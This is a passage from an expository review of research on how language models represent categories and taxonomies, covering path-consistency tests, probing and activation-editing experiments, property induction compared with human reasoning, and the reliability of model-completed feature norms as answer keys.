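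The Qwen2.5 pair differed in how they processed whole questions. The vision-trained model's vectors separated questions about a category of the thing in the scene, such as canines for a dog, from questions about an unrelated category, such as birds, more clearly than the other model's did. The researchers used only items where every answer is no, so the separation can't just reflect the answer the model was about to give. This suggests that the vision-trained model represented the link between dogs and canines more strongly while processing the question, although the researchers did not show that this caused its better answers.

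The question "Is it true that a dog is a mammal?" gives the model both concepts and the relation to judge, whereas in the scene task the model has to find the dog in the description, recall without being prompted that it is a mammal, and often check its colour or material too. Misra and colleagues found a similar split with the wug and the dax, where models had learned about robins but could not keep track of which creature was one.

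It is less clear why images would help. Qin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL did better on links between things that look alike, such as horses and other equines, than on links between things that don't, such as fish and other vertebrates. The effect they estimated for the text-only model was weaker and not statistically significant. But the two estimates (0.52 and 0.23, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.17) are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

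### Getting a whole path right

A model that uses a taxonomy consistently should be able to place a species at every level. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested this with multiple-choice questions such as "Given the Anemone Fish, what is its taxonomic classification at the phylum level?" All four options come from the same level, and the wrong ones are those that an image-matching program rated most similar to a photograph of the species. The model gets credit for a species only if it is right at every level:

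$$\text{path consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{L_i}\mathbb{1}[\text{answer for species }i\text{ at level }j\text{ is correct}]$$

Here $N$ is the number of species and $L_i$ the number of levels for species $i$. The product is 1 if all the answers are correct and 0 otherwise, much like COPEN's score for chains of concepts. For birds, the model has to give the order, family and genus, so guessing would succeed 1 time in 64.

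The next table shows path consistency on the text-only questions. The Qwen and LLaVA models are the language parts of open vision models.

| Model | Birds | Plants | Animals | Animals in WordNet | Artefacts in WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 33.5% | 28.5% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.9% | 64.2% | 52.1% | 68.1% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 90.6% | 72.9% | 67.9% | 82.2% | 41.9% |
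| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 93.0% | 87.8% | 83.1% | 84.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 89.6% | 42.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that open models lack taxonomic knowledge and that this limits their image recognition. They don't extend the claim to GPT-4o, which scored nearly perfectly on biology in 2024. When given photographs instead of names, GPT-4o got only 43% of the animal paths right, so its difficulty there was mainly with the images.

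The scores for artefacts probably reflect WordNet more than the models. Three models of very different ability all scored 41% to 42%, which suggests that they failed many of the same questions. Tan and colleagues describe WordNet's intermediate categories for artefacts as abstract and vague. They had already corrected some of its errors, such as listing "musical instrument" beside "instrument" instead of under it, but others may remain.

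The results here also depended on which wrong options the model was given. In the photograph version, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's path consistency for plants rose from 18% to 70% when the researchers replaced the similar wrong options with random ones.

### Encoded but not expressed

Some of Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the smaller models encode more of the taxonomy than their answers show. They trained linear classifiers to read each level of the plant taxonomy from the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's language component. When the model was given only a plant's name, the classifiers were almost perfectly consistent in the deeper layers, but the model's answers got only 64% of the paths right. They conclude that the model encodes the hierarchy but can't fully decode it into answers.

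The classifiers learned from 2,508 species and were tested on 1,763 others from the same higher categories. One of the paper's animal prompts uses the Latin name *Caenurgina crassiuscula*, which begins with the genus. If the plant names have the same form, a classifier that had learned one species in a genus could place the others by recognising the first word of the name. Near-perfect classification would then require much less knowledge of plants than it seems to.

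Two other experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, the researchers put the complete bird taxonomy into the prompt, so the model only had to look up each species. Its path consistency rose from 66% to just 75%. A lack of stored facts can't explain the remaining errors, because every answer was in the prompt.

In the other experiment, Tan and colleagues trained the model further on questions about photographs of plants. On the text-only questions, its path consistency rose from 64% to 85% for plants and from 52% to 66% for animals. Questions about plants can hardly have taught the model which family a beetle belongs to, so it must have become better at using what it already knew about animals, or at handling this kind of question. Tan and colleagues also found that most of the language models they checked became more consistent on most taxonomies after vision training. Both results agree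 with Qin and colleagues' finding.

### Does the encoded hierarchy affect the answer?

Tan and colleagues' classifiers can't show whether the model uses the information they detect. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering the information and checking whether the model's answers changed. They studied two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

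For each parent, such as France, they computed a direction in the model's internal space that is typical of the things under it. To read a parent from the model, they took the vector for "Paris" and found the parent direction that matched it best. To test whether the direction matters, they changed the vector while the model was completing "Paris is part of":

$$h\leftarrow h+\beta\,\lVert h\rVert\,(v_{\text{Germany}}-v_{\text{France}})$$

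Here $h$ is the model's vector for "Paris", the two $v$ terms are the parent directions, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The test items came from parts of the hierarchy that the researchers had not used to fit the method. For places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on Asia and Africa.

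In Llama 3.1 8B, they read the right parent 75% of the time, averaged over the five subjects, and the edits succeeded 56% of the time. Random changes of the same size succeeded only 0.1% of the time. The hierarchy they found in this model therefore affects its output.

The result for Qwen3 14B was weaker. For organisms, Sakata and colleagues read the right parent 80% of the time, but only 12% of the edits worked. They interpret this as information that the model encodes but uses little. However, they had kept only items that each model answered correctly, so Qwen3 14B must have used some information about the parents. Most of the edits may have failed because the method found a different trace of the hierarchy from the one the model relies on.

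This selection also limits what we can conclude from the study about Tan and colleagues' results. The hierarchy influences answers when the model is right. Finding out whether it is also present, but ineffective, when the model is wrong would require running the same experiment on wrong answers.

Sakata and colleagues also checked whether changing a thing's parent would change the categories further up. After they moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco in Llama 3.1 8B, the model preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia. Across all the edits that should have changed the continent, it changed 63% of the time, but the country changed only 30% of the time. Since the country often stayed the same, the model can't usually have worked out the continent from the new country. More likely, the direction for Morocco already includes something about Africa.

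### Newer models as referees

The most recent evidence on category questions comes from *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), a guessing game in which 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, had to identify a hidden category such as ANIMAL. The player receives three examples, proposes three more things at a time, and is told whether all three belong. A second copy of the same model is given the hidden category, judges each proposal, and decides whether the player's final guess means the same as that category.

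A person checked a sample of the referees' verdicts against WordNet. Most models were right 85% to 95% of the time. A bias towards yes could inflate that figure, but the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.2-Chat scored 0.98 on both proposals and final guesses, which means about one disagreement in the 100 verdicts of each kind.

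These were easy questions by Sun and colleagues' standards. The hidden categories were all broad (animals, artefacts, body parts, food and plants). Another copy of the same model supplied the things to be judged, so the model probably had information about them. The lower levels of Glottolog or the NCBI taxonomy would be a harder test for the stronger models OpenAI has released since.

Models that refereed well did not always play well. The small GPT-5-Nano gave fairly good verdicts (0.81 and 0.72) but won only 12% of its games, while GPT-5.2-Chat, the best player, found the hidden category in 75%. The three starting examples came from a narrower category, so a player might see three vertebrates when the answer was ANIMAL. It could find out that VERTEBRATE was too narrow only by proposing something outside its current guess, such as insects. Models that mostly proposed things that fit their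 current guess won fewer games, whereas wrong verdicts from the referee had no clear effect. Artefacts were the hardest category, and most models won between 0% and 30% of those games. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute this to how varied artefacts are, since it is harder to see what a guitar has in common with a church or a warship than to generalise from vertebrates to animals.

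## Category or mere similarity? How new properties spread

Most people told that robins have sesamoid bones (small bones inside tendons, such as the kneecap) would think that sparrows have them too, even if they had never heard of these bones before. They would be less sure about whales. Extending a property from one thing to another like this is called property induction, and people may do it in two ways. They may reason that robins and sparrows are both birds, and that birds tend to have the same kinds of bones. Or they may find robins and sparrows alike, without thinking about birds in general.

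Reasoning from category membership and reasoning from similarity usually lead to the same answer, because members of a category tend to resemble one another, but in some cases the answers differ. A reasoner who relies only on category membership should extend a property of birds to penguins as readily as to robins, while one who relies only on similarity might extend it to bats before penguins. The wug experiments could not distinguish the two, because a model that reads "A wug is a robin" learns both the wug's category and what it resembles.

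### What makes an argument strong

Psychologists usually study induction with a property that people know nothing about, so that the answers have to come from what people know about the categories. Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, proposed that an argument from robins to sparrows is strong partly because robins resemble sparrows, and partly because robins resemble birds in general, BIRD being the smallest category that includes both. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, use a version of this model in which the strength of the argument is

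$$\alpha\,\text{sim}(\text{robin},\text{sparrow})+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\text{sim}(\text{robin},c)$$

Here $C$ is the set of birds, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the similarity of robins to sparrows is 0.9, and the average similarity of robins to birds is 0.6. The strength is then 0.75. The smallest category that includes both robins and whales is animals, which is much wider. If the similarity of robins to whales is 0.1 and the average similarity of robins to animals is 0.3, the strength is only 0.2.

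This model uses similarities, but it also needs categories, because its second term depends on which animals count as birds. Other psychologists give categories a larger role. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) note that people expect the members of a natural kind, such as tigers, to share internal organs and genetic structure, even when one member doesn't look much like the others.

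### People and GPT-4

Han and colleagues showed 110 people pairs of arguments about mammals, birds or vehicles and asked which argument made a stronger case for its conclusion. Every argument was about an unspecified "property P". The 792 pairs tested eleven effects that Osherson's group had described. The researchers gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete. The table shows six of the effects. The last two columns give the number of subject areas, out of three, in which people or GPT-4 significantly preferred the argument the theory predicts is stronger. "Reversed" means they significantly preferred the other argument.

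| Effect | Predicted stronger | Predicted weaker | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robins and blue jays → sparrows | robins and blue jays → geese | 3 | 3 |
| Typicality | robins → all birds | penguins → all birds | 3 | 3 |
| Diversity | hippos and hamsters → all mammals | hippos and rhinos → all mammals | 0 (1 reversed) | 2 |
| Outsider added, general conclusion | crows and peacocks → all birds | crows, peacocks and rabbits → all birds | 3 | 2 |
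| Outsider added, specific conclusion | flies → bees | flies and orangutans → bees | 2 | 0 (3 reversed) |
| Inclusion fallacy | robins → all birds | robins → ostriches | 1 | 0 (1 reversed) |

People and GPT-4 agreed on similarity and typicality. Sparrows and geese are both birds, so membership in the category BIRD can't explain why robins seem to be better evidence about sparrows than about geese, though a narrower category, such as songbirds, still could.

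People and GPT-4 disagreed most clearly about arguments like the one from flies to bees. Adding orangutans widens the smallest shared category from insects to animals, and people tended to find the longer argument weaker. GPT-4 judged it stronger, and its written reasoning often treated any extra example as extra support. Han and colleagues suggest that people assume someone chose the facts to be helpful, and a helpful person arguing about bees would not mention orangutans. GPT-4's answer is still defensible, because a property that flies and orangutans share is probably common among animals, so bees are likely to have it too. The researchers acknowledge that models may sometimes be reasoning better than people when their answers differ.

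The inclusion fallacy is a more direct test of whether a model relies on category or similarity. The fallacy is to treat a fact about robins as better evidence about all birds than about ostriches, even though "all birds" includes ostriches. Someone who goes by similarity may make this mistake, because a robin is more like a typical bird than like an ostrich, but someone who uses categories consistently would not. With birds, GPT-4 significantly preferred the argument about a single species. It could have been using the category, but it also preferred narrower conclusions in other comparisons, so it may just have been cautious about claims with "all".

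GPT-3.5 showed almost none of the effects, largely because its choice depended so strongly on the order of the two arguments. An earlier study by the same group, which presented the arguments in both orders, found effects of similarity and typicality in GPT-3.5. The model's failure here is therefore better evidence about the format than about its knowledge of birds.

In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments from 0 to 100. When the conclusion was about one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4's ratings matched people's nearly as well as the similarity model's predictions did using human similarity ratings. But when the argument went from one species to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to generalise so broadly from so little evidence.

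They also tried a few arguments about real properties, for which overall similarity can be misleading. If poodles can bite through wire, German shepherds almost certainly can. The same fact about Dobermanns is weaker evidence, because Dobermanns are powerful dogs. GPT-4 chose the Dobermanns as the stronger evidence, since they are more like German shepherds, and made the same kind of choice in three other examples. Four examples are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that GPT-4 relied on overall similarity even when it was misleading.

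Another reason for caution about the results that match people's is that GPT-4's training text probably included discussions of Osherson and colleagues' well-known paper. The model may have learned some of the effects from those discussions.

### Shovels, hoses and spears

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, wrote questions in which category and similarity can favour different answers, such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" This question tests inheritance, because it asks whether a property of a general concept also applies to a specific one. Unlike the wug prompts, it doesn't state the is-a link, so the model has to supply it. They were following up a 1998 study by the psychologist Steven Sloman, who found that people extended new properties from birds to robins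 more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

The test has 2,016 pairs of a general category and one of its members, and another 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members are the concepts most similar to the category, and half are the least similar. The table shows how Google's Gemma 2 9B answered four questions that begin "Given that garden tools are daxable". The last column is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

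| Question about | Member of GARDEN TOOL | Similarity to GARDEN TOOL | Share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| shovels | yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| hoses | yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| spears | no | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| hams | no | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Category membership must have affected the model's answers, because similarity alone would have given spears a higher share of "Yes" than hoses. But membership was not the only influence, since hoses got a lower share of "Yes" than shovels, and the model slightly preferred "Yes" for spears instead of rejecting them.

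Both category membership and similarity affected the answers of all four models, which were instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They chose the answer that fits the taxonomy 79% to 90% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. On average they leaned towards "Yes" for members, including the less similar ones, and towards "No" for non-members, with one exception (Llama 3 8B on similar non-members). Among both members and non-members, they leaned more towards "Yes" for the more similar concepts. When the question switched properties, as in "birds are daxable" followed by "robins have feps", they preferred "No" at least 83% of the time, so they were not just answering "Yes" whenever the two nouns were related.

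How much similarity seems to matter depends on how the researchers measured it. A measure based on how words with a given meaning appear in text had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.42 with the share of "Yes" answers. A measure based on people's judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68. But people had judged only specific objects, so Rodriguez and colleagues placed BIRD among them by averaging the vectors for its members. This is a flaw in the second measure, because the vector for a crow is close to the one for BIRD partly because it was included in the average. Some of the apparent effect of similarity may therefore be an effect of membership.

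### Swapping part of an internal state

To find out how the models arrived at these answers, Rodriguez and colleagues altered the models' internal vectors in the middle of a question. They used pairs of questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that orchids are daxable?" and the same question about robins. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the question about robins and save the vector it computes at a chosen layer and position, for instance at the end of the word "robins".
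2. Run the model on the question about orchids up to the same layer and position.
3. Replace part of the orchid vector with the matching part of the robin vector.
4. Let the model finish, and check whether its answer has changed from "No" to "Yes".

Everything else in the model still comes from the question about orchids, so if the answer changes, the swapped part must carry information that affects whether the model extends the property.

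The hard step is choosing which part to swap. A vector contains thousands of numbers, and information about categories is probably spread over many of them. An invented example with two numbers shows how a swap can still work. Suppose the orchid vector is (1, 3) and the robin vector is (7, 1), and that the category information is in the sum of the two numbers, while their difference carries something unrelated. The orchid vector should then take on the robin's sum, 8, and keep its own difference, −2. The result is (3, 5), which differs from both original vectors in both places, so exchanging single numbers could not have produced it. In general, the new vector is

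$$h_{\text{orchid}}+P\,(h_{\text{robin}}-h_{\text{orchid}})$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that carries the wanted information. In the example, the whole difference is (6, −2) and $P$ keeps (2, 2).

The researchers did not know in advance which combinations of numbers mattered, so they trained $P$ on 3,000 questions and tested it on about 1,000 others. At the best location in each model, the swap produced, 80% to 90% of the time, the answer the taxonomy predicts. Swaps worked well at the end of the second noun and at the end of the prompt, but poorly at the first noun. Like a probing classifier, $P$ could succeed because of its own training, so the researchers also trained swaps to make the models choose between two arbitrary words, "chart" and "view", and these swaps always did worse.

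They then tested the original swaps only on questions where category and similarity conflict, such as those about hoses and spears. Success fell by 3 to 5 points with the text-based measure of similarity, and by 17 or 18 points, to between 63% and 67%, with the measure based on human judgements. In another experiment, they trained $P$ only on questions where category and similarity agree, and success again fell when they tested it on questions where they conflict. They conclude that the two kinds of information are fundamentally entangled in the models.

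This evidence seems too weak for that conclusion. A swap can only transfer whatever the model computed for the other question. If the model mistakenly classifies spears as garden tools, a swap that correctly transfers that mistake is counted as a failure. The test set covered nearly all the pairs left over from training, so it must have included many that the models got wrong. The success rates on it are within 4 points of the models' ordinary accuracy. The drop may therefore only repeat the behavioural finding that similarity influences the answer. A model could represent membership and similarity separately and combine them before the point where the researchers intervened. The researchers would have to look for a way to change one without the other at earlier points, and fail to find it, to show that the two can't be separated.

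Reversing the questions gives some evidence that more than similarity is involved, because the is-a relation, unlike similarity, works in only one direction. When Rodriguez and colleagues asked whether birds are daxable given that robins are, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" for 24% to 49% of the member pairs. A "Yes" to the reversed question isn't necessarily a mistake, since a property of robins is good evidence about birds.

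The researchers took swaps at the second noun that had turned "No" into "Yes" and tried them on the reversed questions. If the swapped part had carried only the information that the two things are alike, the swaps should have worked in both directions. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they worked only 6% to 16% of the time. However, the reversed question also puts a general term where a specific one used to be, which may be why the swaps failed. In the small Gemma 2 2B, they worked 71% to 77% of the time, so the swapped information in that model could be little more than similarity.

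### Eight invented things

Tests on real animals are also limited because animals like robins and sparrows often appear in the same texts, and researchers can't change what a model has already read. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, therefore invented eight things with names like "bisder" and "ruper" and taught models about them. They arranged the eight in a tree, with two groups of four that each divide into two pairs. All eight things share two properties, and each group and each pair has two more that only its members share.

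The two members of a pair therefore share six properties. Each shares four with the other pair in its group and two with the things in the other group. The training text never mentions these groups. It consists of sentences such as "Studies indicate that bisder gruffles deakly", in 30 different wordings.

The researchers resumed training two families of open models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). For 5,000 steps, they added four passages about the invented things to every 28 passages of ordinary training text. The added passages also gave the bisder a unique property, "chubbles bragely", which never appeared with the ruper, the other member of its pair. Each of the six things outside the pair had a unique property too. A model that generalises by category should be more likely to give the ruper the bisder's unique property than any of the other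 six unique properties.

Sobotka and colleagues call the size of this preference the induction advantage:

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\left(\log p(P\mid f(E))-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{C_i\in C}\log p(C_i\mid f(E))\right)$$

$E$ is the ruper, $P$ is the bisder's special property, and $C$ contains the special properties of the other six things. $F$ is a set of 12 test wordings, ten of which did not appear in training, and $f(E)$ is a wording with the ruper's name filled in. Suppose that in one wording the bisder's property has a log-probability of −3.0 and the other six have −4.5, −4.8, −5.0, −5.0, −5.2 and −5.5, which average −5.0. The advantage for this wording is 2.0, so the bisder's property is about 7.4 times as probable as a typical one of the six. If a second wording gives 1.0, the average over the two is 1.5, compared with zero for a model with no preference.

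During training, the models came to give the highest probability to facts they had read, a lower one to the bisder's property when the text was about the ruper, and the lowest to the properties of the other six. The bisder's property had a clear advantage over those of the other six, but this disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties, so it did not come from the names or the sentence patterns.

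Training also changed the models' internal vectors. Afterwards, a program that grouped the names by the similarity of their vectors recovered the whole tree for OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it for Pythia 160M. When the researchers ran the program on the models before this training, it did not group the right names together. The tree's shape is not evidence of learning, because the program always produces a balanced tree. Once the passages about the invented things stopped, the facts and the advantage both faded within a few hundred steps.

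### Earlier training helps, size does not

Models that had read more ordinary text before meeting the invented things generally showed a larger advantage. But larger models showed a smaller advantage when given the same amount of text about the invented things. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately and so gains less from grouping things by what they share. In the Pythia family, larger models did memorise the facts faster, which supports this. But each model kept the learning rate from its original training, so size was not the only difference between them.

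A smaller advantage may not be a weakness, either. For thousands of steps, every training batch contained the statement that the bisder chubbles bragely, but none contained the same statement about the ruper. A careful reader might conclude that the ruper doesn't do it. Someone who hears once that robins have sesamoid bones has no such reason to think sparrows lack them.

In another experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by training Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B only on the shared properties and introducing the special ones in the prompt. After a few examples, both models were more likely to extend a new property within the pair than outside it, so they could apply a grouping learned in training to a property introduced only in the prompt. When the examples in the prompt implied a different grouping from the one in training, the models shifted to the prompt's grouping as the number of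 examples grew.

### What invented things can and cannot settle

Because the names and properties were all new, no model could have memorized the answers or read about these arguments in a psychology paper. Some of the invented words resemble real ones ("cokol" is close to the Czech word for falcon), but the researchers repeated the main experiments three times with new words in new places in the tree. They also controlled which facts appeared together. The advantage must therefore come from the pattern of shared properties, which a test on real birds such as robins and sparrows could not show as clearly.

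But this pattern defines both the categories and the similarities. The bisder and the ruper belong to the same pair because they share six properties, which also makes them more similar to each other than to anything else in the set. A model would extend a property from one to the other whether it had formed a category for the pair or only compared their properties. The recovered tree is consistent with both explanations, because things that share six, four or two properties would fall into the same tree even if the model represented only their similarity. Some psychologists explain human induction by similarity, without assuming that people represent categories at all.

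Adding a name for each category would not be enough to separate the effect of category from that of similarity. If every member has the name as well as the shared properties, the name is just another shared property, as Sobotka and colleagues point out about labels such as "is an animal". The researchers would need to present a model with something that has the name of one category but most of the properties of another, and see which category's new property the model gives it. *When Looks Are Everything* describes a similar experiment with children aged 4 and 5, using invented animals whose appearance conflicted with their category. The children learned the categories easily and used them to classify the animals, but ignored them when deciding which animals shared a new property.

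## Listing and checking properties against human norms

Experimenters can decide what is true of a creature they invent, but for real animals and objects they need another source for the answer key. For properties, they usually use feature norms, which are lists of properties collected from people. These lists leave out most of what people know, so a model can lose points for a correct answer. Researchers have recently begun using models to fill the gaps, but if the completed lists are then used to test models, the models will be graded partly against answers that came from models.

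### What people leave off their lists

To make feature norms, researchers give people a concept such as "giraffe" and ask them to list its characteristic properties. They merge answers that mean the same thing, such as "is furry" and "feels furry", and build a table with a row for each concept and a column for each property. A cell contains 1 if people listed the property for that concept and 0 if they didn't.

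People list the properties that seem worth mentioning, which are often the ones that set a thing apart, so a 0 in the norms doesn't mean that a property is false. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "has a long neck", which people list for giraffes and swans but for little else. When asked directly, most people agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks too.

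In the CSLB norms, people listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals. Misra and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had counted every unlisted property as false. A model would therefore score about 4% for labeling "can breathe" true of all 152 animals and about 96% for labeling it false of all of them.

The McRae norms of 2005 record how many of 30 people listed each property of a concept. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) uses these counts to score people's preference between two opposing properties, such as "warm" and "cool". Most of the human scores are close to 0 or 1, whereas models' scores are spread much more evenly across that range. But the paper's formula gives a property that one person listed the same score as a property that all 30 listed, as long as nobody listed the alternative. The extreme human scores therefore come partly from the way people make lists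 and don't show that people have extreme opinions.

Misra and co-workers extended the CSLB norms by hand for COMPS. The extended set has 521 concepts and 3,645 properties, which make about 1.9 million combinations, so some gaps probably remain. Asking people about every combination is more thorough. For the Belgian Leuven norms, four people judged hundreds of thousands of concept-property pairs, but only within particular subject areas.

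### Letting models check the rest

Suresh and colleagues wanted the same thoroughness for 786 concepts and about 8,200 properties, which make 6.4 million pairs. Fifty people supplied the properties. The researchers tested language models against human judgements, then used the models to decide which properties were true of which concepts.

For this test, 556 people judged 10,545 randomly chosen concept-property pairs, with at least five judgements for each pair. They were told to accept properties that are only sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog, but they still disagreed on about 40% of the pairs. The researchers used the 6,122 pairs with unanimous answers as the answer key for the models. They asked each model whether a property was true of a concept and told it to reply with one word, "True" or "False".

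Most properties are false of most things, so plain accuracy would reward a model for always saying "False". Suresh and colleagues therefore used signal detection, a method that separates two rates. The hit rate is the share of true pairs that the model accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false pairs that it accepts. They combine into a single score:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

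Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, so $z(0.5)$ is 0. A model that answers "True" at the same rate for true and false pairs scores 0, whatever the rate. A model that accepts 95% of true pairs and 20% of false ones scores $1.64 - (-0.84)$, or about 2.5. A second model accepts fewer pairs of both kinds, 85% of true ones and 2% of false ones, and scores $1.04 - (-2.05)$, or about 3.1. It misses more true properties than the first model but is better at telling true from false.

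The models are now out of date. GPT-4o did best when the prompt included two solved examples. Flan-T5 XXL was the best open model, and when given the examples, it beat GPT-4o without them. It answered "True" too often, which gave it many hits but also many false alarms. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o check the pairs that an open model had labelled true, and kept only those GPT-4o also labelled true. This improved every open model's score and beat GPT-4o alone, probably because two models seldom make the same false alarm.

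Suresh and colleagues used Flan-T5 XXL and GPT-4o in this way to complete the table, and they call the result NOVA. The human lists had about 20 properties per concept, and NOVA has about 700. In the human lists, 78% of the properties belonged to only one concept, compared with 5% in NOVA. They conclude that people know far more about these concepts than earlier norms suggested.

That is surely true, but some of the 700 properties will be false. The pair of models scored above 3 on the test, as does the cautious model in the example. If 650 of the 8,200 properties were true of a concept, that model would accept about 550 of them and about 150 false ones. A table produced with a score of 3 could therefore have a fifth of its entries wrong. The test also left out the pairs on which people disagreed, where models probably make more mistakes.

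The published counts are also puzzling. According to the paper, Flan-T5 accepted 534,010 pairs before GPT-4o checked them, or 679 per concept. With the 20 that people had listed, the total is already about 700. Either GPT-4o rejected almost nothing, or one of the figures comes from a different stage of the process.

### When models write the answer key

NOVA is meant for research on people, but a table this large would also be a tempting key for testing models. Any key with mistakes distorts scores, as when WordNet led researchers to mark correct hypernyms wrong. Suppose that a share $e$ of the answers in a true/false key are wrong, and that a model is right with probability $a$, independently of the key's mistakes. The model's expected score is then

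$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the ranking is still correct.

The ranking can fail when a model shares the key's mistakes. If GPT-4o wrote the key, GPT-4o will score close to 100% however many mistakes it made, and a better model will lose a point wherever it is right and the key is wrong. Other models trained on similar text may share some of the mistakes and also score too high. Scores against such a key measure similarity to GPT-4o, and they become less useful as models improve.

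Suresh and colleagues tested NOVA against people's judgments without relying on a model's verdict. They chose 1,424 questions on which NOVA and the human lists gave different answers, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser. The lists put the accordion closer to the geyser. People's majority choice agreed with NOVA 86.2% of the time and with a set of word vectors 60.4% of the time.

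This is good evidence that NOVA captures similarity better than the sparse human lists. It is weaker evidence that individual entries are correct, because two instruments that share hundreds of properties will still score as similar even if dozens of those properties are wrong. A test of whether a model knows that accordions have keys depends on that entry being right. The pairs that people checked themselves would make a more reliable answer key, although a much smaller one. For pairs on which people disagree, a tester could compare the model's probability of "True" with the share of people who answered "True", instead of treating one answer as correct.

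### Do different tasks reveal the same concepts?

Much of the same team had earlier used listing and checking to find out whether a model has stable concepts at all. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, took 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools, and measured how similar they are to one another in three ways:

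- People listed properties of each thing, and others checked every property against every thing. Things with more properties in common count as more similar.
- People saw a word such as "shovel" and chose which of two others was closer to it in meaning.
- People rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7.

The researchers turned the results of each task into a map on which similar things are close together. They compared maps using the squared Procrustes correlation, which measures how well one map fits another after rotation and rescaling, with 1 being a perfect fit. The human maps agreed well, with values of 0.96 between listing and choosing, 0.84 between listing and rating, and 0.72 between choosing and rating. The listing data came from Dutch speakers in Belgium, and the rest were collected from Americans many years later.

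GPT-3, now obsolete, then did the same tasks. The table shows the share of the variation in each human map that GPT-3's maps explained.

| GPT-3's task | Human listing | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing and checking | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choosing the closer word | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's maps agreed with each other less than the human maps did. Agreement between its listing and choosing maps was 0.72, but its rating map's agreement with either of them was below 0.5. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stable "core" of concepts, so each prompt brings out a different organisation. Step-by-step reasoning brought models closer to people, but made only some of them more consistent across tasks.

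GPT-3 did quite well on two tasks and badly on the third, so the table supports the narrower conclusion that its weakness may lie in turning a judgement into a number from 1 to 7. The choice of concepts also makes high agreement easier to reach. Reptiles and tools are so different that any task that separates them will produce roughly the same map, and both the human lists and the human choices mostly reflected this division.

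The checking step also gives reason for caution about NOVA, because it shows that a table can evidently get similarities right while many of its entries are doubtful. GPT-3's own lists contained some strange entries, such as wings for an anvil. Checking raised the number of positive entries from 786 to 7,845, or 45% of all combinations, which seems far too many when half the things are reptiles and half are tools. Yet the resulting map accounted for 89% of the variation in the human listing map.

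Newer models' results still vary widely with the task. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, the models listed properties of abstract words such as "justice". Another model sorted the answers into types, such as sensory experience, emotion and word association, and the paper correlated each word's mix of types with the mix in people's answers. The best model reached a correlation of 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a similar experiment with concrete words, models reached 0.36 to 0.53, compared with 0.92 for people.

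In another task, the models rated how strongly they related nouns to things such as colour, emotion and morality. The best correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, out of a possible 0.87 or so. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level in rating but only 32% in listing. Using a model to sort the answers raises the circularity problem again, but when the researchers sorted some answers by hand, the correlations changed by only about 0.01.

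This result is compatible with GPT-3's doing better at listing than at rating, because GPT-3's lists matched people's well only after it had checked every property, and its unchecked lists did worse. Both studies therefore suggest that a model's list is a poor guide to what it will accept as true when asked. The same is true of people's lists for giraffes and cellos. Models also mention more word associations and fewer feelings than people do.

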